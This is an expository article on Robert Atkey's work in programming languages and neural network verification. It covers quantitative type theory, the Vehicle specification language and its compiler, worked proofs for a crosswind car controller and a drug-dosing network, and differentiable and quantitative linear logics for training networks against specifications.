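# Robert Atkey on specifying and verifying neural networks

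## Robert Atkey's research and the basic ideas of neural network verification

Robert Atkey is a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow who studies programming languages. Since 2020 Atkey has also worked on neural network verification, which means proving mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as its designers require. Atkey has done nearly all of this work with colleagues at several other universities, and its best-known result is Vehicle, a language for writing down such requirements.

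A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, built from layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by constants (weights), adds the results and another constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function (the activation). Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule or can see it by looking at the constants, so it is hard to predict what the network will do with a new input. This matters more when the network controls something. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, mention cooling towers at CERN and advisory systems for pilots.

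### Types, and types that count

A type describes a kind of value, such as "whole number" or "list of names". In many languages the computer checks types before the program runs, so a program that tries to add a name to a number never starts. Strathclyde's Mathematically Structured Programming Group, to which Atkey belongs, lists Atkey's main interest as the semantics of richly typed languages, meaning an exact mathematical account of what their programs mean, and particularly type systems that control resources such as memory. The earliest paper in dblp's bibliography *Robert Atkey*, from 2004, is already about separating resources in a small formal language. According to Atkey's profile at the University of Strathclyde, Atkey also worked at the company Contemplate in 2013 and 2014 on ThreadSafe, a tool that finds bugs in Java programs whose parts run at the same time.

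*Syntax and Semantics of Quantitative Type Theory* (Atkey, 2018) addresses a problem with dependent types, which are types that can mention values. A dependent type can specify a list of exactly n numbers instead of just a list of numbers, so the type checker can reject a program that reads the sixth entry of a list of five. But the operation that adds an element to the front of a list of length n has to mention n in its type, and a naive compiler will store that n in memory beside each element. If it stores n as n tally marks, a list of 1,000 elements comes with 499,500 marks that the running program doesn't need.

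Conor McBride, of the same Strathclyde group, had proposed a solution, which was to mark each variable with the number of times the running program uses it. In the simplest version, the marks are 0, 1 and "many". A variable marked 0 is mentioned only in types, and the compiler can erase it. The counts combine by ordinary arithmetic. Mentioning a variable in a type adds 0 to its count. If a function uses its argument twice, and computing the argument uses some resource once, the call uses that resource 2 × 1 times. But McBride's version had a bug. Because it allowed any mark on the result of an expression, a programmer could not always replace a variable with an expression of the same type, a step that type theories depend on constantly. Atkey fixed this by allowing only 0 or 1 on results, and then built mathematical models in which the marks track real consumption of resources. Brady (2021),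 in *Idris 2*, made the theory the core of a new version of the programming language Idris.

Machine learning is closer to this work than it looks. A network that reads small images might take an array of exactly 784 numbers and return exactly 10, a constraint that a dependent type can express. And the languages in which engineers state requirements for networks have been poor by a language designer's standards. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) found that VNN-LIB, the de facto standard format for putting questions to verification tools, had no formally defined syntax or meaning. A requirement that takes one line of mathematics ran to a couple of thousand lines for an image network. In ONNX, the companion format that stores the network itself, the explanation of convolution (a basic operation in image networks) was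 one English sentence. It is hard to know what a proof establishes when nobody has fixed the meaning of the statement it proves. Atkey did not write that paper, but the problem it describes is a lack of semantic precision, and the Strathclyde group's page lists "semantically precise domain specific languages for Machine Learning" among Atkey's interests.

### Specifications and robustness

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program or network must do. A sorting program is easy to specify, since its output only has to contain the same items as the input, in order. A network that recognises pedestrians is hard to specify because this would require defining "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and someone who could do that probably wouldn't need to train a network. Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University, who has led much of the work in this area, calls this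 "the problem of the missing spec" in a project summary hosted by Imperial College London.

Partial specifications are still possible, and some come from the task. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid another, and its designers wrote down nine properties it should have. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one of them: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network should never advise "clear of conflict".

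Robustness, by contrast, needs no knowledge of what the inputs stand for. Interest in it began when machine-learning researchers discovered, about a decade ago, that changes to an image too small for a person to see could flip an accurate network's answer. Cordeiro and colleagues define a network f as robust around an input x̂ if

for all x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

The bars measure distance, and whoever writes the specification picks the small constants ε and δ. The formula means that whenever an input x lies within ε of x̂, the network's output at x lies within δ of its output at x̂. For networks that sort inputs into classes, a common variant requires every x within ε of x̂ to get the same label as x̂.

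The formula covers every input x within ε of x̂. There are infinitely many such inputs, and almost none of them are in the training data, which is why Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone. Robustness is also not enough to make a network useful, since a network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust.

### Testing one neuron, and proving something about it

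Take the smallest possible network, a single neuron with weight 2 and bias −1:

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1), for x between 0 and 1

The activation here, which replaces negative totals with 0, is called ReLU and is very common. Suppose the specification is that the output always lies between 0 and 1. Testing x = 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 gives 0, 0, 0.6 and 1, which all meet the specification, but this checks only four of infinitely many inputs. A proof covers all of them. If x lies in [0, 1], then 2x lies in [0, 2], so 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], and replacing negative values with 0 gives an output in [0, 1].

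Robustness can be checked the same way. Two inputs that are ε apart give totals 2ε apart, and ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the neuron is robust everywhere with δ = 2ε. With δ = ε, the claim is false, because the inputs 0.8 and 0.85 are 0.05 apart but their outputs, 0.6 and 0.7, are 0.1 apart. Testing only inputs below 0.5 would not reveal this, because the output there is always 0.

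A neural network verifier automatically proves that a trained network has a property for all inputs in a range, or finds a counterexample. Usually the property has the form "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q", and the tool searches for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. For the neuron above, it would look for an x in [0, 1] with f(x) > 1. If 2x − 1 is negative, the output is 0, which is not above 1. Otherwise the output is 2x − 1, which exceeds 1 only when x is greater than 1 and therefore out of range. No counterexample exists, so the property holds. Marabou, the most important verifier for Vehicle, works in a similar way, turning the network into linear constraints and splitting into cases where an activation function changes slope. Each ReLU neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and much of the work in designing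 a verifier goes into ruling out large groups of them at once.

Other verifiers pass ranges of values through the network, as the first proof above did. This is faster but can overestimate the range of possible outputs. For example, if x is in [0, 1], simple interval arithmetic gives x − x a range of [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vehicle* that when such a tool fails to prove a property, the user does not know whether a counterexample exists.

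In an interactive theorem prover, such as Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person builds the proof and the computer checks each step. In Agda a theorem is a type and its proof is a program of that type, so dependent types are used for both programming and proving. Theorem provers are good at arguments a verifier cannot make, for instance that a car stays on the road however long it drives. They are bad at verifying networks, because a human prover works by breaking a problem into meaningful parts, and the inside of a network has no such parts. According to *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025), the largest network verified entirely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers could handle up to millions.

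### From refinement types to Vehicle

In its early attempts, the group tried to use one language for everything. *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (2019) proposed using F\*, a language that combines dependent types with the SMT solver Z3. An SMT solver automatically decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. People had already connected Z3 to Python, but they could not reason directly about the Python objects that implemented the network. In F\*, the claim refers to the network itself, which leaves less room for error.

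Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural networks, secure by construction*, developed the idea; the other authors were Daniel Kienitz, Atkey and David Aspinall. They built two libraries, StarChild for F\* and Lazuli for Liquid Haskell, around refinement types. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached, such as "integers greater than five", and an SMT solver checks the condition. Robustness fits this notation neatly. Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020), in *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, write it as

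f : (x : ℝⁿ {‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε}) → (y : ℝ {y = ŷ})

This type contains the functions that return ŷ for every input within ε of x̂. Checking that a network has this type is therefore the same as verifying that it is robust, and the user need not know that a solver is involved.

The documentation of *StarChild* demonstrates it on one neuron that computes logical AND. The neuron has two inputs, each with weight 228,300/13, and a bias of −337,910/13. F\* first confirms the four ordinary cases, then proves that the gate stays correct when each input is off by up to 0.24. The tightest case has one input at 0.24 and the other at 1.24. There the neuron's total is (228,300 × 1.48 − 337,910)/13 = −2, just on the "false" side. With a margin of 0.25, the same corner gives about +349 and the gate wrongly answers "true". Checking only the four ordinary cases would not reveal where the gate fails, because their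 results don't depend on the margin.

The approach did not scale to larger networks, as Kokke and colleagues acknowledged in their abstract. According to the documentation, F\* "chokes up" on the larger of two example networks trained on small pictures of clothing. Komendantskaya and colleagues considered a similar network, which reads handwritten digits and has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It has 784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770 constants, and each of its 784 inputs appears at least 1,280 times in the query. They expected that to overwhelm any SMT solver, although the network is tiny by machine-learning standards. Smooth activations are harder still, because they involve exponentials, which most SMT solvers do not support. Komendantskaya and colleagues knew of only one solver that handled such functions directly, and it came with a warning that it had little hope beyond four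 or five continuous variables.

The notation had worked, but the general-purpose solver had not. That suggests keeping the types and using a tool made for networks to do the arithmetic. The next project, AISEC, took roughly this approach, with funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. Its name is short for "AI Secure and Explainable by Construction" and alludes to Isaac Asimov and the three laws of robotics. Heriot-Watt led the project, with Edinburgh and Strathclyde as co-hosts, and Atkey was one of the investigators. They planned to use types to build safety and security requirements directly into AI programs, in a development environment that lawyers as well as engineers could use. Self-driving vehicles and chatbots were the test cases. The University of Edinburgh's *AISEC* record lists two EPSRC awards, of £456,154 and £382,190,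 and says the project ran from September 2020 to December 2024.

The first Vehicle paper appeared in February 2022. Daggitt and colleagues kept the network in the standard file format that engineers already use, sent the arithmetic to Marabou, and passed the verified property to Agda for use in a larger proof. Their example was a simulated car steered by a network of more than 20,000 neurons, whereas earlier proofs in Coq had dealt with networks of 10 or 20. They admitted that a network this size was "complete overkill" for the task, so its size is better evidence of what the tools could handle than of how hard the problem was.

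The 2025 Vehicle paper has six authors, all of whom had been on AISEC's team, and it ends with a statement of what each contributed. Matthew Daggitt, Wen Kokke, Atkey and Komendantskaya did the conception and analysis, with help from Luca Arnaboldi. Daggitt and Kokke implemented the tool, with help from Atkey and Natalia Slusarz. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and Atkey prepared the manuscript. Daggitt and colleagues also cite a set of Agda proofs, by Atkey, Daggitt and Kokke in that order, that Vehicle translates specifications correctly for training and for verification. Atkey did not co-write the August 2026 paper that connects Vehicle to more theorem provers; by then he had spent two years leading a separate project on quantitative logic.

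## The embedding gap and how Vehicle bridges it

A neural network verifier proves facts about a network in isolation, but safety is usually a property of the larger program that calls the network. Computer scientists call a program that combines ordinary code with a neural network a neuro-symbolic program. Proving one safe requires combining a fact about the network with an argument about everything around it. Vehicle's designers built the language to do this, and since 2022 they have explained it with the same example, a car on a windy road.

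### A car in a crosswind

A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while the wind pushes it sideways. Boyer, Green and Moore posed the problem in 1990 with a hand-written controller, which the Vehicle group replaced with a neural network. At each time step, a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line. The controller receives this reading and the previous one, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The sensor's error is at most 0.25, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step. The goal is to prove that the car always stays on the road, between positions −3 and 3.

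In the model, each new position is the old position plus the sideways velocity plus the wind speed. If the previous position was p₀ and the current one is p₁, the last step moved the car by p₁ − p₀. The next step moves it by the same amount plus two changes, the controller's output c and the wind's shift d.

next position = p₁ + (p₁ − p₀) + c + d

The controller does not receive p₁ and p₀, only the readings s₁ = p₁ + e₁ and s₀ = p₀ + e₀, where e₁ and e₀ are the sensor's errors. Rewriting the equation in terms of the readings gives

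next position = (c + 2s₁ − s₀) − 2e₁ + e₀ + d

The errors and the wind can contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75. That leaves 1.25 of the 3 metres for the bracket, so the car is safe at the next step if

|c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25 whenever s₁ and s₀ are both between −3.25 and 3.25

While the car is on the road, its readings stay within that range, because it is at most 3 metres from the centre and the error is at most 0.25. So if the car was on the road for the last two steps, it will be on the road for the next one. It starts in the centre, at rest and with no wind, and the first step takes it at most 1 metre away. By induction, it stays on the road forever.

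A controller that returned s₀ − 2s₁ would make the bracket exactly 0, so this is not hard for a network to learn. The example is useful because of the structure of its proof.

### Three lemmas, and the one that nobody could prove

The condition on the controller is in metres, but networks learn best from numbers on a small, standard scale, so engineers usually rescale the inputs first. Here the formula (x + 4)/8 turns readings from −4 to 4 into numbers from 0 to 1. In the 2025 Vehicle paper, Daggitt and colleagues call this step the embedding function, e. An unembedding function, u, converts the network's output back into a meaningful quantity, though for the car it leaves the output unchanged. If f is the network and s is the surrounding program, the whole system is s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where u ∘ f ∘ e means "apply e, then f, then u".

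The quantities that people understand, such as metres and wind speed, make up the problem space, and the rescaled numbers make up the embedding space. The proof needs a property for each level. Ψ is the property of the whole system (the car stays on the road), Φ is the condition on the controller in metres, and Ξ is a condition on the network in rescaled numbers. Daggitt and colleagues then split the proof into three lemmas:

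- **System lemma:** for every h, Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h))
- **Linking lemma:** for every g, Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
- **Network lemma:** Ξ(f)

The network lemma and the linking lemma together imply Φ(u ∘ f ∘ e). The system lemma then gives Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)), which is the goal.

Interactive theorem provers handle the system lemma well (for the car, the induction above), and verifiers such as Marabou handle the network lemma. Neither kind of tool suits the linking lemma. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary code in e and u, or about problem spaces that contain discrete things such as categories. In a theorem prover, the user would have to write out Ξ by hand and reason about it. This takes only a little school algebra for the car's two inputs, but for an image network Ξ can involve tens of thousands of inputs, none of which means anything to a reader. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical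 method for the linking lemma the embedding gap. In practice, people wrote the specification separately for each tool and judged informally that the versions agreed.

### Writing the specification once

With Vehicle, the user writes Φ, e and u in one file, and the compiler works out Ξ. A specification for the car looks like this:

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
current  = 0
previous = 1

@network
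controller : Readings -> Tensor Real [1]

rescale : Readings -> Readings
rescale s = [(s ! current + 4) / 8, (s ! previous + 4) / 8]

plausible : Readings -> Bool
plausible s = forall i . -3.25 <= s ! i <= 3.25

steersWell : Readings -> Bool
steersWell s = -1.25 < controller (rescale s) ! 0
                 + 2 * (s ! current) - (s ! previous) < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall s . plausible s => steersWell s
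```

A tensor is an array of numbers, `Tensor Real [2]` is the dependent type of arrays with exactly two entries, and `s ! current` picks out one of them. The file gives only the network's type, and the user supplies the network itself when running the compiler. Everything except `rescale` is in metres, so an engineer who knows about cars but not machine learning can check it.

Marabou looks for examples, so the compiler negates the property and asks for a pair of readings that violates it. The bracket can be too high or too low, which makes two queries. The compiler then names the numbers that enter and leave the network: x₀ = (s₁ + 4)/8, x₁ = (s₀ + 4)/8, and y₀ for the output. Solving for the readings gives s₁ = 8x₀ − 4 and s₀ = 8x₁ − 4. After substitution, the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the bracket becomes y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. Marabou therefore has to find x₀ and x₁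 between 0.09375 and 0.90625 such that

y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25 (first query)

y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75 (second query)

If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies the specification. Suppose a bad network always returns 0. Marabou could then solve the first query with x₀ = x₁ = 0.75, since 12 − 6 = 6. Vehicle translates this back into two readings of 2 metres, which a person can understand. The car is travelling 2 metres from the centre and the controller does nothing. With the worst errors and wind, the car's next position is 3.75 metres from the centre, which is off the road.

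The linking lemma now holds for every network if the compiler's algebra is right, so users do not have to prove it for each project.

The algebra is harder in general than in the car example. The VNN-LIB query format allows only the network's own inputs and outputs as variables, as Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey explain in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024). This is because many verifiers work by pushing ranges of values through the network. A compiler that targets an ordinary SMT solver could declare s₁ and s₀ as extra variables and leave the solver to relate them to x₀ and x₁, but one that targets VNN-LIB has to eliminate them first. Eliminating n variables one by one takes on the order of n³ steps, or about 480 million for a small image of 784 pixels.

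Their algorithm first tries to solve for the whole array at once, and breaks it into rows and then single entries only if that fails. It also finds places where a specification applies the same network to the same input twice, because every extra copy can greatly increase the verifier's work. Vehicle compiled the full ACAS Xu specification into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. For robustness, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, up to 6,000 inputs. When Daggitt and colleagues forced the algorithm to work entry by entry, it soon became impractical.

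The compiler must still be able to invert the embedding. If its equation solver handles only linear equations, the rescaling must be linear too. Even so, this is a large improvement on the first version of Vehicle, which could not rearrange x = v + 2 into v = x − 2. In that 2022 version, the car's network took its readings directly in metres, so there was hardly any embedding gap.

### Rejecting a specification and saying why

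Vehicle cannot prove anything that the verifier behind it cannot. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so a specification may not multiply two unknowns. It also checks only whether an input exists that satisfies the constraints. Negation turns a "for all" claim into this kind of check, but does not help with a claim that mixes "for all" and "there exists". For example, a network f can produce every output if for all y there exists an x with f(x) = y. A counterexample would be a y that no x produces, and checking even one candidate y would take a complete search over x.

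Users can easily write such a specification by accident. A user might define `inRange y` to mean that some x gives f(x) = y, and use it safely to say that 0 and 1 are possible outputs. Writing `forall y . inRange y` somewhere else then breaks the rule, although neither line looks wrong. Some Vehicle specifications are over 300 lines long, and existing tools give little help in finding the problem. In *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers*, Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues (2023) gave F\* a claim of this kind. It returned "incomplete quantifiers" and advice to raise resource limits, which would not have worked.

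Vehicle uses its type checker to detect non-linear expressions and alternating quantifiers. The compiler adds a label to every number type, recording whether the value is constant, linear or non-linear in the unknowns. Each true-or-false type gets a second label for the quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") inside it. A constant times a linear value is linear, while the product of two linear values is non-linear. `not` swaps "for all" with "there exists", and putting `forall` around an expression that contains `exists` produces the forbidden "alternating" label. The type checker infers these labels in the same way that it infers ordinary types, so the user never sees them.

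Each label also records where it came from, so the compiler can explain a rejection. In the example above, the compiler points to the `exists`, then to the call of `inRange` that brought it in, then to the outer `forall`.

The check sometimes rejects a harmless specification. In `[x * x, 0] ! 1 <= 1`, the program throws away the product and compares 0 with 1, but the type checker still labels the expression non-linear. Daggitt and colleagues answer that users should avoid such fragile specifications, since they can always rewrite them. They also offer an alternative, which is to compile first and run the check only when compilation fails. Vehicle then accepts every valid specification, but an error message is occasionally inaccurate.

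The group says the limits come from the verifiers, and that Vehicle can accept more as verifiers improve. By 2026 Vehicle could express non-linear constraints, but the verifiers that handle them did not yet support the current VNN-LIB standard.

### Passing the result to Agda

Finishing the car proof in Agda requires `safe` as a theorem. Vehicle generates an Agda file in which the controller is a postulate, a function assumed to exist without a definition. The file contains a call back to Vehicle in place of a proof of `safe`.

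Agda users recheck their files several times a minute. Marabou needed about 20 seconds to verify the car's network in 2022, and large networks can take hours or days, so calling the verifier at every check would make Agda unusable. Vehicle saves the verifier's answer in a cache along with a hash of the network file, a short code that changes when the file's contents change. Each time Agda checks the theorem, Vehicle recomputes the hash and compares it with the saved one. If somebody has retrained the network since the verification, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails. In the 2022 version, a user could still edit the statement of the theorem in the generated file and Vehicle would not detect the change. Daggitt and colleagues attributed this to a missing feature in Agda, whose macros could not find the file that called them.

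In 2022 this design let the group verify a network three orders of magnitude larger than those in the earlier Coq proofs. The comparison is a little unequal, because those proofs put the network inside Coq, while Vehicle keeps it out of Agda and relies on Marabou. But no known method could have put 20,000 neurons inside a theorem prover, so any proof had to rely on a verifier.

### Four theorem provers and a medical device

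Agda was the first target mainly because the group knew it well. It has no standard library for real numbers or calculus, so it is poorly suited to modelling physical systems. In the August 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues extended Vehicle to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, an industrial prover used in finance, and proved the car safe in all four provers. Connecting each prover took under 1,000 lines of code inside Vehicle, compared with about 60,000 lines of Haskell for training and verification. Only the Agda and Rocq versions use the proof cache so far.

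Theorem provers such as Agda distinguish between a Boolean, which a program can compute, and a proposition, which needs a proof. Vehicle's users write only Booleans, to keep the language simple for machine-learning engineers. During type checking, the compiler labels each expression as a Boolean or a proposition, and it generates two versions of a function if the specification uses it both ways.

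Their new example is a device that doses patients with the antibiotic vancomycin. A network takes the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The claim is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long treatment continues. Automated tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a limited period, rarely more than a few hundred time steps.

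After a single dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where V is the volume of blood and kₐ and kₑ measure how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The proof assumes that the device always waits at least this long between doses. By the time of a new dose, the contributions of all the earlier ones are then past their peaks and can only shrink. So the network is safe if, at every dose,

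current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ safe limit

and induction on the number of doses does the rest.

For a given patient, the peak is the dose times a constant, so the condition is linear and Marabou can check it. The constant is usually irrational, so the specification uses nearby values that make the estimated peak slightly too high. Rocq, which has good libraries for calculus, proves that these values never underestimate the peak. This is a better demonstration of the method than the car example, because each tool does something that the other could not. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. The network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, and the group trained it with Vehicle from the same specification.

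The theorem rules out an overdose in a model that treats the body as one well-mixed pool of blood. It does not show that the treatment works, since a network that always returned a dose of 0 would also pass.

### What the proofs take on trust

A user of these theorems has to trust Vehicle's compiler, a problem that Atkey, Daggitt and Kokke address with proofs in Agda. The proofs give each specification two meanings, one as ordinary mathematics and one as a formula for a solver. The main theorem for verification states that the formula has a solution exactly when the original specification does, whatever function the network computes. The difficult part was if-then-else, which can occur inside arithmetic and has to be moved outwards before a solver can accept it. An earlier published proof about a similar database language had a bug connected with the same feature.

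The Agda formalisation covers only part of Vehicle, described in its documentation as a core subset of the language. The published theorem treats real numbers as rationals and covers only "there exists" queries, although the authors consider the other permitted kinds a minor extension. The group has argued informally, but not proved in Agda, that the newer algorithm for large arrays and the translation to theorem provers are correct. The Agda proofs also concern a mathematical model of the compiler, while the compiler that people run is a separate Haskell program.

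Users also have to trust Marabou. If a bug made it miss a counterexample, Agda would accept a false theorem. The planned remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the verifier's reasoning that a theorem prover can check. Other researchers have shown that checking such certificates is feasible, but Vehicle does not yet use them.

Building Vehicle inside a theorem prover, as many projects do with other solvers, would remove the need for much of this trust, but Daggitt and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that this is impractical. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, has about 3,500 operations, but earlier attempts to represent trained networks in theorem provers supported three. They also know of no theorem prover that can train a network. They think the risk of a mismatch between Vehicle and a theorem prover is low because Vehicle's language is so small.

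Computer arithmetic is a harder problem. Vehicle's specifications are about real numbers, but a deployed network calculates with rounded numbers of 4 to 32 bits. The group acknowledged in 2022 that this compromises soundness, and in 2025 still described it as an open problem. Their newer compilation algorithm would remain correct for rounded numbers if its equation solver did, but the verifier would also have to model the rounding. For the car, the allowances of 1.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 1 add up to exactly 3, which leaves no room for rounding error. An engineer could make room by proving a bound slightly smaller than 1.25, but would first need to know how large the rounding error can get.

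## Training a network from its specification

Vehicle can prove a specification only if the network meets it, and a network trained only on data usually does not. Ordinary training uses gradient descent to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones in the data. The computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the loss is measured only at the data points, training does not push the network towards the specification between them.

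*Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (Flinkow and Monahan, 2026) gives the example of a network that controls a gliding drone. If the drone is just above its intended path, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the network should make it pitch up. A network trained only on data satisfied this rule in none of the sampled cases. With the rule added to its training, it satisfied the rule in all of them, and a deliberate search for violations found none about 95% of the time. But its error on the original task was 3.4 times as large.

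### Turning a property into a loss

Researchers call this method property-driven training. Vehicle compiles the property into a second loss, which measures how badly the network violates it. The translation relies on a differentiable logic, which replaces "and", "or" and "≤" with arithmetic that has useful gradients. One of the first designed for machine learning was DL2, from 2019. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, set out its main rules:

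- a ≤ b costs max(a − b, 0)
- "A and B" costs the sum of the two losses
- "A or B" costs their product, which is 0 if either loss is 0

For the car in the crosswind, the controller's output c and the readings s₁ and s₀ had to keep b = c + 2s₁ − s₀ between −1.25 and 1.25. Ignoring the difference between < and ≤, DL2 turns this into

loss = max(b − 1.25, 0) + max(−1.25 − b, 0)

Suppose both readings are 2 metres and the controller returns −0.45. Then b = −0.45 + 4 − 2 = 1.55, which exceeds the bound by 0.3, so the loss is 0.3. Lowering the controller's output by 0.1 would lower the loss by 0.1, so gradient descent changes the weights to make the controller steer harder towards the centre. If the controller returns −1 instead, b is 1 and the loss is 0.

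Training cannot try every possible pair of readings, so it alternates between two steps. First, projected gradient descent searches for a bad case by moving the input within the permitted range in directions that raise the loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss for that case. The full objective is usually the ordinary loss plus λ times the worst specification loss found near each data point, where λ sets the balance between the two.

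Vehicle's users can define a logic other than DL2 in about 20 lines of Vehicle's own language, by giving a value for "true", a value for "false" and an operation for each connective. They could use a fuzzy logic (Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product or Yager), whose truth values run from 0 to 1, or STL, whose truth values can be any real number. Varnai and Dimarogonas adapted STL in 2020 from a logic for signals that change over time.

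None of these logics guarantees that the trained network satisfies the specification. The search can miss a violation, and training may leave a small one in place when that improves predictions. Flinkow and Monahan report that in an earlier comparison every differentiable logic improved test results, but none gave strong formal guarantees. A verifier still has to check the network, and if the check fails, the engineer retrains the network and runs the check again.

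### What existing logics cannot do

Property-driven training assumes that lowering the loss brings a network closer to satisfying its specification. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, first posted in May 2026) calls this match between loss and specification "adequacy" and argues that nobody had properly justified it. Matteo Capucci is a mathematician who works with the Strathclyde group, and the other co-authors are Charles Grellois, Daggitt and Komendantskaya.

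DL2 comes with a theorem that the loss is 0 exactly when the network satisfies the property. Capucci and colleagues object that in practice the loss is never exactly 0. A single pair of readings can have a loss of 0, as above, but training covers a whole range of inputs. The theorem gives no meaning to a loss of 0.01 and no reason why it should be better than 0.3. Capucci and colleagues conclude that satisfaction itself should come in degrees, since it makes little sense to pass one network and fail another that behaves almost identically.

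Another difficulty is that the traditional logical connectives can have gradients of zero. Logicians traditionally interpret "and" as the minimum of two truth values and "or" as the maximum. The minimum of 2 and 0.5 is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if the 2 changes slightly. The gradient is therefore 0 for the higher value and 1 for the lower, so it gives no information about how to improve the side with the higher value. Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted connectives whose result rises whenever either input rises, a property they called shadow-lifting.

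They also proved that no connective can be shadow-lifting, associative and idempotent at once. Associative means that grouping doesn't matter, and idempotent means that "A and A" has the same value as A. A short argument shows why. Write a ∘ b for "a and b". If the connective is associative and idempotent, then

a ∘ (a ∘ b) = (a ∘ a) ∘ b = a ∘ b

With shadow-lifting, different second inputs always give different results, so a ∘ b must equal b. The same argument applied to the first input shows that a ∘ b equals a. Every a would then equal every b, which is impossible.

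Each logic therefore lacks a desirable property. Gödel logic uses the minimum, so it is not shadow-lifting. STL is not associative. DL2 is not idempotent, so writing the same condition twice doubles its penalty.

### Linear logic with numerical proofs

Capucci and colleagues start from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In ordinary logic, a proof can use an assumption any number of times. Linear logic treats assumptions as resources that run out. If tea and coffee cost one euro each, you can buy either with one euro, but not both. Linear logic therefore has two kinds of "and". The multiplicative kind, A ⊗ B, means having both at once, and each needs its own resources. The additive kind, A ∧ B, means that you can choose either one with the same resources. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*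 that any logic with numerical truth values must work somewhat like this, because repeating a number usually changes the total.

The new logic is p-hard Quantitative Linear Logic, or pQLL. "Quantitative" here refers to degrees of truth, whereas in Atkey's quantitative type theory it refers to how often a program uses a variable. Truth values run from 0 (completely false) to infinity (completely true), with 1 as the neutral point. For positive, finite values a and b, the main operations are:

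| Formula | Truth value |
|---|---|
| not A | 1/a |
| A ⊗ B (multiplicative "and") | a × b |
| A ∨ B (additive "or") | (aᵖ + bᵖ)^(1/p), the p-sum |
| A ∧ B (additive "and") | (a⁻ᵖ + b⁻ᵖ)^(−1/p), the harmonic p-sum |

The number p is the hardness. For the additive "and" of 2 and 0.5 again, p = 1 gives 1/(1/2 + 1/0.5) = 0.4, a little below the minimum of 0.5. The gradients are now 0.04 for the 2 and 0.64 for the 0.5, so training adjusts both sides, and adjusts the weaker one more. At p = 2 the result is 0.485, with gradients of about 0.014 and 0.91. As p grows, the p-sum approaches the maximum and the harmonic p-sum approaches the minimum.

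These connectives are associative and shadow-lifting, so they cannot be idempotent. Combining a with itself gives a/2^(1/p), which is half of a at p = 1 but 93% of it at p = 10. DL2 also lacks idempotence, but it has no setting that restores it.

In pQLL, both formulas and proofs have numerical values, whereas earlier numerical logics attached numbers only to formulas, and a proof was either valid or not. A ⊢ B means "B follows from A". The basic axiom, A ⊢ A, has value 1. A proof that A follows from "A or A" has two cases, each with value 1, and the rule combines them with a harmonic sum, so at p = 1 the proof has value 1/2. A statement can have many proofs, and its provability is the value of the best one.

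Capucci and colleagues suggest reading these values as exchange rates. If a euro converts into 0.2 of a pizza, and a pizza converts into 3 sodas, then a euro is worth at least 0.6 of a soda. Logicians call this chaining a cut. It corresponds to using a lemma, and in pQLL it multiplies the values of the two proofs.

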